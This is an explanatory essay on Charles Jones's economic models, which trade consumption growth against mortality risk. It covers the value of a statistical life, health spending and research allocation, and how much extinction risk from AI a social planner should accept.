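# Charles Jones's "Life and Growth" and the tradeoff between consumption growth and safety

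## Why the value of life can rise faster than income

Growth theory usually treats new technology as a source of higher consumption. In *Life and Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones asks how fast a society should want to grow when new technologies can also kill people, through pollution, nuclear accidents or engineered viruses, and save them, through vaccines or safer highways. His answer depends on people's preferences. Under assumptions economists routinely make, the value people place on staying alive rises faster than their consumption, so a society that keeps getting richer should eventually give up some consumption growth for safety. Jones later applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence.

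Jones first circulated the argument as *The Costs of Economic Growth*, reissued it in 2011 as the working paper *Life and Growth*, and published the final version in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016. In a research summary also called *Life and Growth*, Jones (2013) traces his interest partly to a question the economist William Nordhaus liked to ask friends: would you rather have the health care of 2000 with the average income of 1900, or the reverse? Over that century, American incomes rose about sevenfold and life expectancy rose from under 50 years to 77. Nordhaus concluded that the two gains were worth about the same.

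The mechanism comes from Hall and Jones (2007), *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, which set out to explain why the share of resources Americans devoted to health care rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. Robert Hall and Jones proposed that health is a luxury in the economist's sense, meaning that people sensibly spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer. Someone who already owns two cars gets little from a third, but an extra year of life is another year of enjoying everything they have. Hall and Jones offered this as a more basic reason than the usual ones, expensive new technology and badly designed insurance, and pointed out that the share had risen in virtually every advanced country, however it paid for care. *Life and Growth* extends the argument from medicine to safety in general, and from how a society spends its income to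 how fast it should want consumption to grow.

### What a year of life is worth

Economists write the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year of consuming an amount c as a function u(c). Marginal utility, u′(c), is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption, and it falls as the person gets richer. The number γ (gamma) sets how fast it falls. At γ = 1 doubling consumption halves marginal utility; at γ = 2 doubling consumption cuts it to a quarter. Jones uses the function

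u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

which becomes ū + log c (the natural logarithm) when γ = 1.

In most of economics the constant ū would not matter, because adding the same amount to the utility of every option doesn't change their ranking. It matters here because one of the options is death, to which Jones assigns a utility of zero. At γ = 2 the second term of the utility function is −1/c, which is negative at any level of consumption, so without a positive ū death would rank above every possible life. Many earlier papers left the constant out, as Hall and Jones remark, and so had to keep γ below 1. With ū included, γ can exceed 1, and utility is then bounded. At γ = 2, as consumption grows without limit, −1/c shrinks toward zero and utility approaches ū without reaching it.

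Estimating ū requires evidence about how people trade money against the risk of death. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life, which is based on people's willingness to give up their own income for a lower risk (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, 2019). Suppose each of 1,000 people would pay $2,000 to cut their chance of dying by one in 1,000. Together they would pay $2 million, and on average one fewer would die, so the value of a statistical life is $2 million. US agencies use about $10 million. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025) puts the figure between $7.1 million and $8.5 million for OECD and high-income countries, and at about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries.

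If a life with 40 years remaining is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones (2023) uses this multiple of 6 in *The A.I. Dilemma*. The April 2013 version of *Life and Growth* used 3.5, based on a year of life worth $125,000 and consumption of $36,000.

This multiple is v(c), the relative value of a year of life. A year of life brings utility u(c). Dividing by u′(c) converts that utility into units of consumption, and dividing again by c expresses it in years of the person's own consumption. Since u′(c) = c^(−γ),

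v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ),

or simply ū + log c when γ = 1.

If γ is below 1 and ū = 0, the first term is zero and v(c) stays at 1/(1−γ) as consumption grows, so the value of life rises at the same rate as consumption. At γ = 1, v(c) rises by only about 0.7 with each doubling of consumption. At γ = 2, it equals ūc − 1, which rises slightly more than in proportion to consumption, and at higher γ it rises faster still. In every row of the table, today's consumption is 1 and γ and ū are set so that v is 6 today. The last column is for an example further down.

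| γ | ū | v when consumption has doubled | v at ten times today's consumption | Consumption at which research stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | never |
| 1 | 6 | 6.7 | 8.3 | about 1 million times today's |
| 1.5 | 8 | 9.3 | 23 | about 7.5 times |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 69 | about 3 times |
| 3 | 6.5 | 25.5 | 650 | about 1.8 times |

In Hall and Jones's simplest model, the best ratio of health spending to other consumption is v(c) multiplied by the percentage gain in life expectancy from 1 percent more health spending. A rising v(c) therefore pushes the health share up, unless the returns to medicine diminish fast enough to offset it. In their fuller simulations, with γ = 2, the best share of spending on health passes 30 percent by the middle of this century. With γ barely above 1, the share gradually falls because diminishing returns in medicine outweigh the rise in v(c).

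The utility function gives implausible results at low incomes. Jones acknowledges that below some level of consumption u(c) turns negative, which implies a life worse than death, but sets the problem aside because that level is "very low for plausible parameter values". With γ = 2 and ū = 7, the level is one seventh of today's American consumption, or about $6,000 a year. Many people live on less and plainly do not consider their lives worse than death. This need not undermine an argument about rich societies getting richer, but it is a reason for caution about any calculation that holds γ fixed over a very wide range of incomes.

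### Russian roulette with new ideas

The 2013 version of *Life and Growth* opens with a deliberately bare model. A person lives for one period, starts with consumption c, and decides whether to do research. With probability 1−π the research succeeds and raises consumption by a share g. With probability π it causes a disaster that kills the person. Without research, consumption stays at c and nobody dies. Research is worth doing if

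(1−π)·u(c(1+g)) > u(c).

When g is small, success adds about u′(c)·g·c to utility. Substituting that in and rearranging gives

g > [π/(1−π)]·v(c).

The left side is the growth rate, g, and the right side is the probability of disaster, π, multiplied by the relative value of life, v(c). Since g and π are constant in this model, the comparison changes only through v(c) as consumption, c, rises from one generation to the next.

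With γ below 1 and ū = 0, the value of life relative to consumption stays constant as consumption grows, so if research is worth the risk once, it always is. With γ above 1, this ratio grows without limit, so the expected loss from the risk eventually exceeds the growth gain g, and research and growth stop. The same happens with log utility, even though it has no upper bound, because the ratio is then ū + log c, which also grows without limit.

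The three cases can differ greatly in practice. As an illustration with numbers chosen for convenience, let a period be one year, g = 2 percent, π = 0.1 percent and v = 6 today. The right-hand side is then about 0.6 percent, well below g, so research is worthwhile until v reaches 20. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1 reaches 20 when consumption is three times today's, which takes about 55 years at 2 percent growth. With log utility, v = 6 + log c reaches 20 only when consumption is about a million times today's, which takes about 700 years. If the risk stays the same every year, the chance of a disaster before research stops is about 5 percent with γ = 2 and about 50 percent with log utility. Growth does eventually end under log utility, but in this example it ends too late to give much protection.

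People live for more than a year, but this matters less than one might expect, because someone with more years to lose also has more years in which to enjoy the higher consumption.

When utility is bounded, a sufficiently rich person should refuse the gamble however much consumption it offers, a result the small-g approximation does not capture. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility stays below 7 at any level of consumption, so a gamble with a 0.1 percent risk of death cannot give expected utility above 0.999 × 7 = 6.993. A person with about 143 times today's consumption already has that much utility and should refuse the gamble even for an infinite increase in consumption. Under log utility, a large enough increase always justifies the gamble.

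The disaster in an early draft of *Life and Growth* (Jones 2010) can be read in two ways. It may kill everyone together, as a nuclear holocaust would, or it may strike people independently, as lead paint and asbestos did, so that a small, predictable share of the population dies each period. A person who cares only about their own expected utility faces the same odds in both cases and makes the same choice, but the consequences for society differ enormously. If γ is below 1 and deaths are independent, people live somewhat shorter lives in an economy that grows forever. If γ is below 1 and the risk is shared, the economy grows until the disaster comes, which it does with probability one. If γ is 1 or above, society eventually stops taking the risk and survives if the disaster hasn't already happened. The two risks are equivalent only if the chooser is self-interested, because anyone who also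 cares about later generations has a reason to fear extinction more than scattered deaths with the same expected toll.

Jones calls constant consumption a "somewhat fragile" implication and regards the slowdown in growth as more robust. In the 2010 and 2011 versions of the paper, each generation chooses its own growth rate, and faster growth causes more deaths. If the death rate rises in proportion to growth, consumption again settles at a fixed level whenever γ is 1 or more. If the death rate rises more than proportionally, the first bit of growth adds almost no danger, and when γ is above 1, growth slows toward zero but consumption keeps rising without limit. These simple models also leave out research that makes life safer, which his fuller model includes.

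### Does the value of life really outpace income?

The premise that the value of life rises faster than income can be tested fairly directly. The money value of a year of life is v(c)·c, and in this utility function a 1 percent rise in consumption raises it by γ + 1/v percent. If consumption moves in step with income, that number is the income elasticity of the value of life, which economists have tried to measure. If the elasticity is exactly 1, v stays constant. An elasticity only slightly above 1 is not enough for Jones's argument, because v can then rise for a while and level off. For v to grow without limit, γ must be at least 1, which at v = 6 means an elasticity of about 1.17 or more. With γ = 2, the elasticity today should be about 2.17.

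Studies that compare different people and places find a much lower elasticity. In *The Value of a Statistical Life* (2003), Viscusi and Aldy pooled more than 60 studies from ten countries on the extra pay or other compensation people receive for bearing a risk of death. They estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. Kaplow noted in 2005 that even the upper end of their 95 percent confidence interval is below 1. Taken at face value, their result implies a γ between about 0.33 and 0.43 when v = 6.

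By contrast, two studies that Hall and Jones cite follow the value of life over time and find that it grew roughly twice as fast as income. They are Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn's work on the years 1940 to 1980 and *Survival is a Luxury Good*, by James Hammitt, Jin-Tan Liu and Jin-Long Liu. Their results would put γ at about 1.8.

Newer work has not closed the gap. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, calculated average values from $107,000 in the poorest group of countries to $6.4 million in the richest, and found a higher elasticity in lower-income populations. The direction fits Jones's formula, since 1/v is larger for poorer people when γ is above 1. But his argument concerns societies that are already rich, where the elasticity appears to be lowest. The US Environmental Protection Agency also used a low elasticity in 2016, with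 a central value of 0.4 and a range from 0.08 to 1.0, according to *The income elasticity of global values of a statistical life*.

The estimates may conflict partly because they measure income differently. *Heterogeneity in the Value of Life* reconciles much of their spread with a model in which people choose how much to work over their whole lives, and the elasticity depends on which measure of income is used. The choice of measure matters for Jones because economic growth raises incomes permanently, while a comparison of workers in a single year also picks up good and bad years. The studies over time therefore suit his purpose better. But there are only two of them, and jobs, life expectancy and attitudes to risk also change over several decades, so some of the rise they found may have other causes.

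Indirect evidence supports Jones's argument better, with exceptions. Hall and Jones chose γ = 2 because research on saving, asset prices and labor supply suggested it, though Jones concedes that some studies of saving imply a γ below 1. If γ is near 2, the elasticity that Viscusi and Aldy measured should have been about four times as high. Either the cross-section estimates are a poor guide to what happens as incomes grow, or one utility function cannot describe both how people save and how they treat the risk of death. Health spending rose as a share of GDP between 1971 and 2010 in all 16 OECD countries with figures for both years, but within the United States, people's health spending rises much less than in proportion to their income. Hall and Jones suspect that insurance hides the effect of income by limiting the choices that individuals face.

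An elasticity below 1 would reverse the argument. At 0.55, γ is about 0.38, and v falls from 6 toward 1.6 as consumption grows. People would still put a higher dollar value on their lives as they got richer, but they should accept more risk in return for growth. In the roulette example, the yearly chance of death justified by 2 percent growth would rise from about 0.33 percent toward 1.2 percent, and research would never stop. With an elasticity of 2 today, research in the same example stops when consumption is between three and four times its present level.

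## Life and Growth: dividing research between consumption and safety

The roulette model leaves out research that saves lives, although Jones cites an estimate by Frank Lichtenberg that new drugs account for perhaps 40 percent of the rise in life expectancy between 1986 and 2000. A society worried about safety could therefore move scientists into life-saving research instead of giving up research. Jones built the main model of *Life and Growth* to work out how many scientists it should move and how much consumption growth it would lose.

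### Two kinds of ideas

The model's economy has two sectors, one making consumption goods and the other making life-saving goods, from drugs and surgery to seatbelts, lifeguards and warning labels on cigarettes. Each sector has its own stock of ideas, scientists who add to that stock, and workers who turn the ideas into goods. Jones gives both sectors the same production and research technology so that any imbalance between them comes from people's preferences and from how well safety spending prevents deaths. He also offers a looser reading, in which every technology has consumption features and safety features and researchers choose which to work on, such as making a car engine more powerful or making it pollute less.

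A person's yearly death rate is h^(−β), where h is the quantity of life-saving goods per person and β (beta) is the percentage fall in the death rate when h rises by 1 percent. At β = 0.25, halving the death rate takes 16 times as many life-saving goods. This model differs greatly from the roulette example because consumption ideas do not kill anyone directly. They lead to more deaths only by occupying people who could have worked on safety.

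Suppose society kept fixed shares of its scientists and workers in each sector. Both kinds of goods would then grow at the same steady rate per person, which Jones calls feasible growth. It equals the population growth rate multiplied by

k = αλ/(1−φ).

Here α measures how much a larger stock of ideas raises output, λ measures how much extra scientists raise the flow of new ideas, and φ measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. Together they determine the percentage by which output per worker eventually rises when the number of researchers rises by 1 percent. Jones assumes φ is below 1, so growth would keep slowing if the number of researchers stayed fixed, and steady growth requires a growing population.

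Fixed shares are generally not the best choice. Jones works out what a social planner, an imagined decision-maker, would choose to maximize a typical person's expected lifetime wellbeing. He assumes this person cares only about their own life, but says the results would also hold if they cared about later generations. He sets aside whether markets would reach the same outcome.

### Fewer deaths to prevent, more valuable lives

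The planner divides workers according to a simple rule:

(workers in safety)/(workers in consumption) = β × (death rate) × (value of a life).

The value of a life is measured in years of the person's own consumption. The right-hand side compares the gain from one percent more life-saving goods with the gain from one percent more consumption goods. The first prevents β percent of deaths, each time saving a whole remaining life, while the second is worth one percent of a year's consumption. On the figures used earlier, a $10 million life is worth about 240 years of an average American's consumption. With β = 0.25 and a death rate of 1 percent a year, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.01 × 240 = 0.6, so safety should employ 37.5 percent of all workers. The split of scientists depends on the same product.

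As society gets richer, the death rate falls at β times the growth rate of life-saving goods, which leaves fewer deaths to prevent. Meanwhile, the value of each life relative to consumption eventually rises at γ−1 times the growth rate of consumption. Suppose both kinds of goods grow by 2 percent a year, with β = 0.25 and γ = 2. The death rate falls by 0.5 percent a year and the relative value of a life rises by 2 percent, so their product rises by about 1.5 percent a year and safety should get a growing share of the workforce. In the long run, people move toward safety work if γ−1 is larger than β and toward consumption work if it is smaller.

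| Preferences and technology | Where workers and scientists move | Long-run growth of consumption | Long-run growth of life-saving goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ above 1+β | to safety | slower than feasible | feasible rate |
| γ equal to 1+β | shares settle down | feasible rate | feasible rate |
| γ below 1+β | to consumption | feasible rate | slower than feasible |

When γ is above 1+β, the share of people working in the consumption sector shrinks toward zero by a constant percentage each year. Their number still rises because the population grows faster than the share shrinks, so consumption growth slows but does not stop. Total GDP growth does not fall in the long run, because GDP includes life-saving goods and grows at the feasible rate once safety makes up nearly the whole economy.

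Log utility (γ = 1) eventually ends growth in the roulette model, because the risk from each idea never falls. In the model that divides research between consumption and safety, the death rate falls by a steady percentage each year, while the relative value of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. The falling death rate outweighs the rising value of life, so consumption grows at its full feasible rate. Life-saving goods also grow, at two-thirds of the feasible rate when β = 0.25 and k = 1. For consumption growth to slow in this model, the value of life must outpace consumption by a margin that depends on β.

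The models differ in what determines the risk of death. In the roulette model, each new idea brings a fresh risk however well protected people already are, so only zero growth brings zero risk. In the two-sector model, the death rate depends on how many life-saving goods people have, and those can accumulate while consumption grows. Jones expects that adding safety research to the roulette model would not change its conclusion as long as deaths remained linked to growth. He concedes that economists have "relatively little information" for choosing between the two models. The two-sector model seems to describe medicine and road safety reasonably well. It fits a technology much less well if every advance carries a new chance of catastrophe that existing safeguards can't reduce. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* later used the same two sectors to study how growth changes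 the risk of extinction.

### How much slower should consumption grow?

When γ is above 1+β, the ratio of the best long-run consumption growth rate to the feasible rate is

[1 + β(1+k)]/[1 + (γ−1)(1+k)].

Jones calls this the growth drag, and a lower number means a bigger slowdown. With β = 0.25, γ = 2 and k = 1, the growth drag is 1.5/3 = 0.5. If 2 percent growth a year is feasible, consumption should grow by 1 percent a year, and after 70 years people would consume twice as much as today instead of four times as much. Half of the lost growth comes from a shrinking share of workers making consumption goods, and the other half from a shrinking share of scientists improving them.

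Jones needs values for β and γ to apply the formula. He makes a rough estimate of β from two American trends between 1960 and 2007. Age-adjusted death rates fell by 1.2 percent a year while health spending, adjusted for general inflation, rose by 4.1 percent a year, which gives a β of about 0.29. This is probably too high, because Jones attributes the entire fall in death rates to health spending. Hall and Jones allowed for other causes and found values between 0.10 and 0.25 for people aged 20 to 80. Overestimating β works against Jones's conclusion because it raises the level that γ has to exceed, but even a β of 0.29 puts that level at only about 1.3.

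The evidence on γ is less settled. Values above 1.5 are common in research on asset prices and labor supply, but studies of saving have produced conflicting estimates. They infer γ from how readily people shift consumption between years when interest rates change. People with a high γ shift less, because their marginal utility falls quickly as they consume more in any one year. Robert Hall's 1988 work and several later studies found little shifting, consistent with a γ above 1.3. Annette Vissing-Jorgensen and Orazio Attanasio in 2003, and Jonathan Gruber in 2006, found enough to suggest a γ below 1.

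In the April 2013 draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones calculates the growth drag for twelve combinations, with β at 0.10 or 0.25, γ at 1.5 or 2, and k at 0.5, 1 or 2. The results run from 0.33 to 0.79, with a mean of 0.56. Every combination has γ at 1.5 or more, and so assumes that the value of life rises fast enough to shift people from the consumption sector to the safety sector. The mean is therefore not a best estimate of the drag. At γ = 1.25 and β = 0.25 there would be no drag, and with γ below 1, as the cross-section estimates of the value of life imply, the safety sector would lose people instead.

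Because of the drag, a policy that changes how fast scientists leave consumption research also changes the long-run growth of consumption. In most other growth models of this family, a research subsidy can raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

These results describe the distant future, so Jones also simulated the path to it. He searched for parameters that would make one year on the path resemble the United States of the time, with a year of life worth 3.5 years of consumption, 2 percent GDP growth and a quarter of scientists working on safety. The closest fit had β = 0.60 and γ = 2.7. In the matching year, safety takes 36 percent of GDP, and consumption grows by 1.6 percent. In the long run, feasible growth is 3.2 percent and Jones reports consumption growth of 1.3 percent, although his formula and parameters give about 1.4 percent.

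Consumption growth in this simulation therefore ends up only slightly below its present rate. Most of the gap between that rate and 3.2 percent comes from people giving up faster future growth in exchange for safety. Jones presents the exercise as an illustration, and it should be treated only as one. Its β is twice his rough estimate from American data, its k of about 3.2 is above the 0.5 to 2 range he considers plausible, and his parameter search led to quite different paths from different starting points.

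### Is research moving toward health?

If γ is above 1+β, research should be shifting toward saving lives. This is hard to check because companies, governments, universities and charities all pay for or carry out health research, and the US National Institutes of Health stopped publishing a combined figure in the early 1990s. Jones built a longer series from several surveys. He estimates that health's share of US research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007. In a group of eight OECD countries, including the United States, it rose from about 9 percent in 1991 to 16 percent in 2006. The OECD figures are rougher because they lack industry data for France and Britain and count half of all research on medical, precision and optical instruments as health research.

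The American share may since have risen to about a third. In *U.S. Investments in Medical and Health Research and Development* (2019), Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, put 2018 spending at $194 billion. Data from NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science and engineering, imply total research spending of about $600 billion that year. Research!America and Jones calculated their totals differently, so some of the increase from 25 percent may be due to different definitions.

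Patents show a similar trend. Medical equipment and pharmaceuticals accounted for around 4 percent of US patents in 1963 and more than 13 percent in 1999, according to data Jeffrey Clemens compiled for a paper on how the expansion of health insurance affected medical innovation. That expansion is a rival explanation for the trend.

Health research is also an imperfect stand-in for the model's safety sector. It includes work on knee replacements and cosmetic surgery, which mostly don't extend life, and leaves out work on safer highways and swimming pool fences. Jones acknowledges this and says he aims to show that the slow-growth case may be relevant, not to test the model.

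A more serious difficulty is that research may follow spending. From 1960 to the late 2000s, health care's share of US GDP rose about as steeply as health's share of research. Companies develop more drugs when people and insurers buy more, whatever the reason. Jones acknowledges this possibility, and some of his other work offers possible explanations for why spending rose. A 2004 model of his reproduces the rise in American health spending with medical progress and a program like Medicare that pays the bills of the elderly. In a 2006 paper, Alan Garber, Jones and Paul Romer argued that insurance subsidizes demand so heavily that drug companies could have too much incentive to innovate. The research and patent figures fit Jones's theory, but they would look much the same if insurance had driven the increase.

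Jones also notes that between 1950 and 2009, American health consumption per person grew by 4.67 percent a year and other consumption by 1.84 percent. If the economy had already reached its long-run path, the ratio of the second rate to the first, about 0.4, would directly estimate the growth drag. Jones calls it only suggestive, because most research still takes place outside health, so the economy must be far from that path.

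The comparison is also weaker than it looks because Jones adjusts both series with the same price index, so the gap between their growth rates is just another measure of the rise in health's share of spending. He uses a single index because the official one for health care misses improvements in quality. One study he cites found that the real price of treating a heart attack, adjusted for quality, fell by 1.1 percent a year between 1983 and 1994. With separate official indexes, the growth rates are 3.10 and 2.05 percent, a ratio of about 0.66.

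### Does rising income explain health spending?

Better evidence would isolate the effect of income. The planner's rule implies that if technology stays fixed and a rich society gets richer, spending on life-saving goods should rise by about γ/(1+β) percent for every 1 percent rise in other consumption. This number is above 1 exactly when γ is above 1+β. With γ = 2 and β = 0.25, it is 1.6.

Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Income and Health Spending*, found a much smaller response. They looked for changes in income that were unrelated to health, because people with higher incomes differ from others in many ways that affect their health. They used the swings in world oil prices between 1970 and 1990, which raised and lowered incomes much more in the oil-rich parts of the American South than in neighboring areas. A 1 percent rise in local income increased hospital spending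 by about 0.72 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval that reaches up to 1.13. From that upper limit, they calculate that rising income explains at most half a percentage point of the 11-point increase in health's share of US GDP between 1960 and 2005.

Taken at face value, an elasticity of 0.72 with β = 0.25 implies a γ of about 0.9, and the planner would move people out of safety. The top of the confidence interval implies a γ of about 1.4. The planner would then still favor safety, but this would slow growth much less than at γ = 2.

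Jones responded to an earlier version of the study with two objections. The first was that oil booms are temporary, and people who expect their income to fall again may save the extra money instead of spending it on health. The second was that the booms were local, so they may not have changed the limited choice of insurance plans. The second objection seems stronger. Local incomes stayed high for years during the oil boom, long enough for people to change their spending, but a richer county in Texas still had Medicare and much the same private insurance as everywhere else. Acemoglu and colleagues say that American institutions shape their estimate and that it does not directly test whether health is a luxury in people's preferences. They also mention a study of elderly Americans by John Moran and Kosali Simon, which used a quirk in Social Security payments and found that spending on prescription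 drugs rose more than in proportion to income.

A local study that compares neighboring areas could also miss the effect of innovation, because companies may respond to rising national income by inventing treatments that lead people everywhere to spend more. Acemoglu and colleagues address this in their *On-line Appendix for Income and Health Spending* (2011) with a model in which companies direct research toward the goods that bring in the most revenue. If health spending grows more slowly than income, the market for health care grows more slowly than the market for everything else. Rising income would then shift research away from health, the opposite of what happens in Jones's slow-growth case.

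That argument starts from the low local elasticity, so it cannot show that the elasticity is also low for permanent, nationwide growth. With an elasticity above 1, the same model would shift research toward health, as Jones proposes. The disagreement therefore depends on how health spending responds when a whole country becomes permanently richer, and neither the oil shocks nor Jones's long-run trends can isolate that response.

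## The A.I. Dilemma: how much extinction risk faster growth could justify

AI may be closer to the roulette example than to the two-sector model, because the same systems that speed up growth could also create a new risk of catastrophe. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth. In the paper's first model, the risk accumulates each year that AI runs, while in the second, society takes a single gamble.

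### A danger that builds up each year

In the first model, AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries an annual extinction risk δ. A social planner chooses how many years, T, to run it. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors consume c₀e^(gT) forever, where c₀ is consumption today. The planner maximizes

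e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of AI is worth the danger as long as g is greater than δ·v(c), which is almost the same rule as in the roulette example. The planner therefore stops when

v(c) = g/δ.

Suppose AI brings 10 percent annual growth and a 1 percent annual extinction risk. The ratio g/δ is then 10, so the planner runs AI until v, the value of a year of life, rises from today's six years of consumption to ten. Under log utility, this happens when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today, so v reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 percent.

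| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2 percent |

If the annual risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts using A.I., whatever the value of γ. Jones says that both risk values are "completely made up" and that he chose them to illustrate the tradeoff.

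The discount rate plays no role in this model, because it scales the value of the future equally with and without AI. The philosopher Toby Ord found this striking, since disagreements about discounting usually decide such comparisons. His *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024) shows that the discount rate cancels out for any technology that permanently multiplies wellbeing by a constant factor. Doubling wellbeing justifies up to a 50 percent chance of extinction, and multiplying it by ten justifies up to 90 percent.

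### What if growth is only 5 percent?

Jones chose 10 percent growth as a generous assumption about AI. At 5 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, g/δ is again 5, and the planner never starts using AI. Any use of AI is justified only if the annual risk is below about 1.7 percent when growth is 10 percent, or below about 0.8 percent when growth is 5 percent.

Economists and AI developers disagree about how much growth to expect. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than 10 percent or more. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 percent, and Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent and beyond. Moll and Imas agree that AI capabilities are exploding and show that a textbook growth model can turn this into explosive growth, but only if several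 conditions hold at once. For example, firms must automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people must keep spending heavily on the automated goods instead of on things that still require human labor or scarce materials. They have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033, a bet they could win even if growth reached Jones's 10 percent.

AI could still be worth using if it produced slower growth, because the danger might be smaller too. Jones suspects that large benefits and large risks go together. With 5 percent growth and a 0.5 percent annual risk, the ratio of growth to risk returns to 10. Under log utility, the planner then runs AI for 80 years instead of 40 and accepts the same one-in-three chance of extinction for the same 55-fold gain in consumption.

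The growth rate matters much less when utility is bounded. If growth rises from 10 to 30 percent while the annual risk stays at 1 percent, the total risk the planner accepts goes from 33 to 55 percent under log utility, but only from about 4 to 5 percent with γ = 2.

### Why richer people should accept less risk

With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the US average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. If AI brings 10 percent growth, the first person should be willing to start using it at any annual risk below 4 percent, while the second should refuse at any risk above about 0.8 percent. No single cutoff suits both of them, even if they agree on all the facts and have the same preferences.

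In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones concludes from differences like these that poorer countries may be more willing to take the gamble than the United States, and that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. The conclusion about entrepreneurs depends on their having unusual preferences. If they had the same γ as everyone else, their wealth would make them more cautious. The conclusion about poorer countries needs care at very low incomes, where the utility function becomes implausible. With γ = 2, it implies that someone at one seventh of average US consumption should accept any risk short of certain death.

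### A single gamble with an infinite prize

Jones's second model asks whether to adopt AI permanently, at the price of a one-time extinction risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. With it, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, an extreme version of what some writers call a singularity. The risk cutoff, the highest one-time risk worth taking, is

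1 − (expected wellbeing without AI)/(wellbeing if AI succeeds).

The table gives the cutoffs from the November 2023 version, which assumes that 1 percent of people die each year without AI. The last two columns give the cutoffs if AI also halves this death rate.

| γ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
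| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The cutoff for infinite consumption is low because utility has a ceiling. At γ = 2, the ceiling is 7, and utility at today's consumption is 6. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, a jump to the ceiling would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth would raise utility toward the ceiling anyway, so the jump adds less, and the cutoff falls to 7.1 percent. If γ is 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result "unappealing" and sees it as a reason to prefer γ above 1.

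Slower AI growth weakens the case for AI less in this model than in the first, because the one-time risk is the same however slowly the benefits arrive. In the first model, slower growth means more years of danger for the same gain. With γ = 2, cutting growth from 10 to 5 percent lowers the risk cutoff only from 4.9 to about 3.2 percent. With γ = 1.01, the same cut in growth halves the cutoff, from 35 to about 17 percent.

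### Longer lives and future generations

Halving the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If people discount their own future wellbeing by 1 percent a year, a lifetime is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of present wellbeing at the old death rate and 1/(0.01 + 0.005) = 67 years at the new one. A 25 percent chance of losing the longer life brings its expected value back to 50. Longer life alone justifies a risk of up to about 25 percent, and higher consumption adds a little more. Extra years are as valuable as the years extinction would take away, so the ceiling on utility does not limit this gain.

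Smaller medical advances also raise the cutoff substantially. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, cutting the death rate from 1 to 0.9 percent roughly doubles the cutoff, from 4.9 to about 9.7 percent. The model's estimates of acceptable risk therefore depend heavily on how much AI improves medicine, which Jones assumes rather than predicts.

Placing more weight on the future lowers the cutoff if AI only raises consumption, because extinction would destroy more value and ordinary growth will make later generations rich anyway. In the 2023 version, a lower discount rate reduces the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ = 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent. That version assumes a fixed birth rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and at a discount rate close to zero those extra people largely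 determine the result.

Jones changed this part in April 2024, so the earlier 91 percent figure no longer applies. The revised model uses separate discount rates for society and individuals and lowers only society's. An individual who still discounts at 1 percent values the doubled lifespan a third more than the old one. The cutoff for longer life alone therefore stays near 25 percent, however much weight society gives to later generations.

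Even the 25 percent figure depends on the assumption that a society without AI never achieves these longer lives. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate within a century or two, later generations would gain little from early AI but would still lose everything in an extinction. A planner who cared about all generations equally would then accept far less risk.

### Ordinary growth, delay and safety work

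The first model has a similar problem, because it allows no growth once AI use stops. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's work in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* by adding 2 percent ordinary growth and spreading the risk over time. With near-log utility, 10 percent AI growth and a 1 percent annual risk, the best period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15. That reduces the total chance of extinction from about 31 percent to 14 percent.

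With γ = 2, AI may not be worth using at all if the economy would grow at an ordinary rate without it. At a 2 percent discount rate, the first year of AI would then add about 0.6 percent to the value of the future but carry a 1 percent risk of losing all of it. The 4.5 years of AI use in Jones's table therefore depend on assuming that the economy would stagnate without AI.

Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety work, and that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Ord compares the situation to buying water. A bottle may be worth a million dollars to someone dying of thirst, but that is a bad price if a nearby shop sells it for a dollar. Most people who worry about extinction from AI want slower and more careful development, which is not an option if the only choices are AI now or no AI at all.

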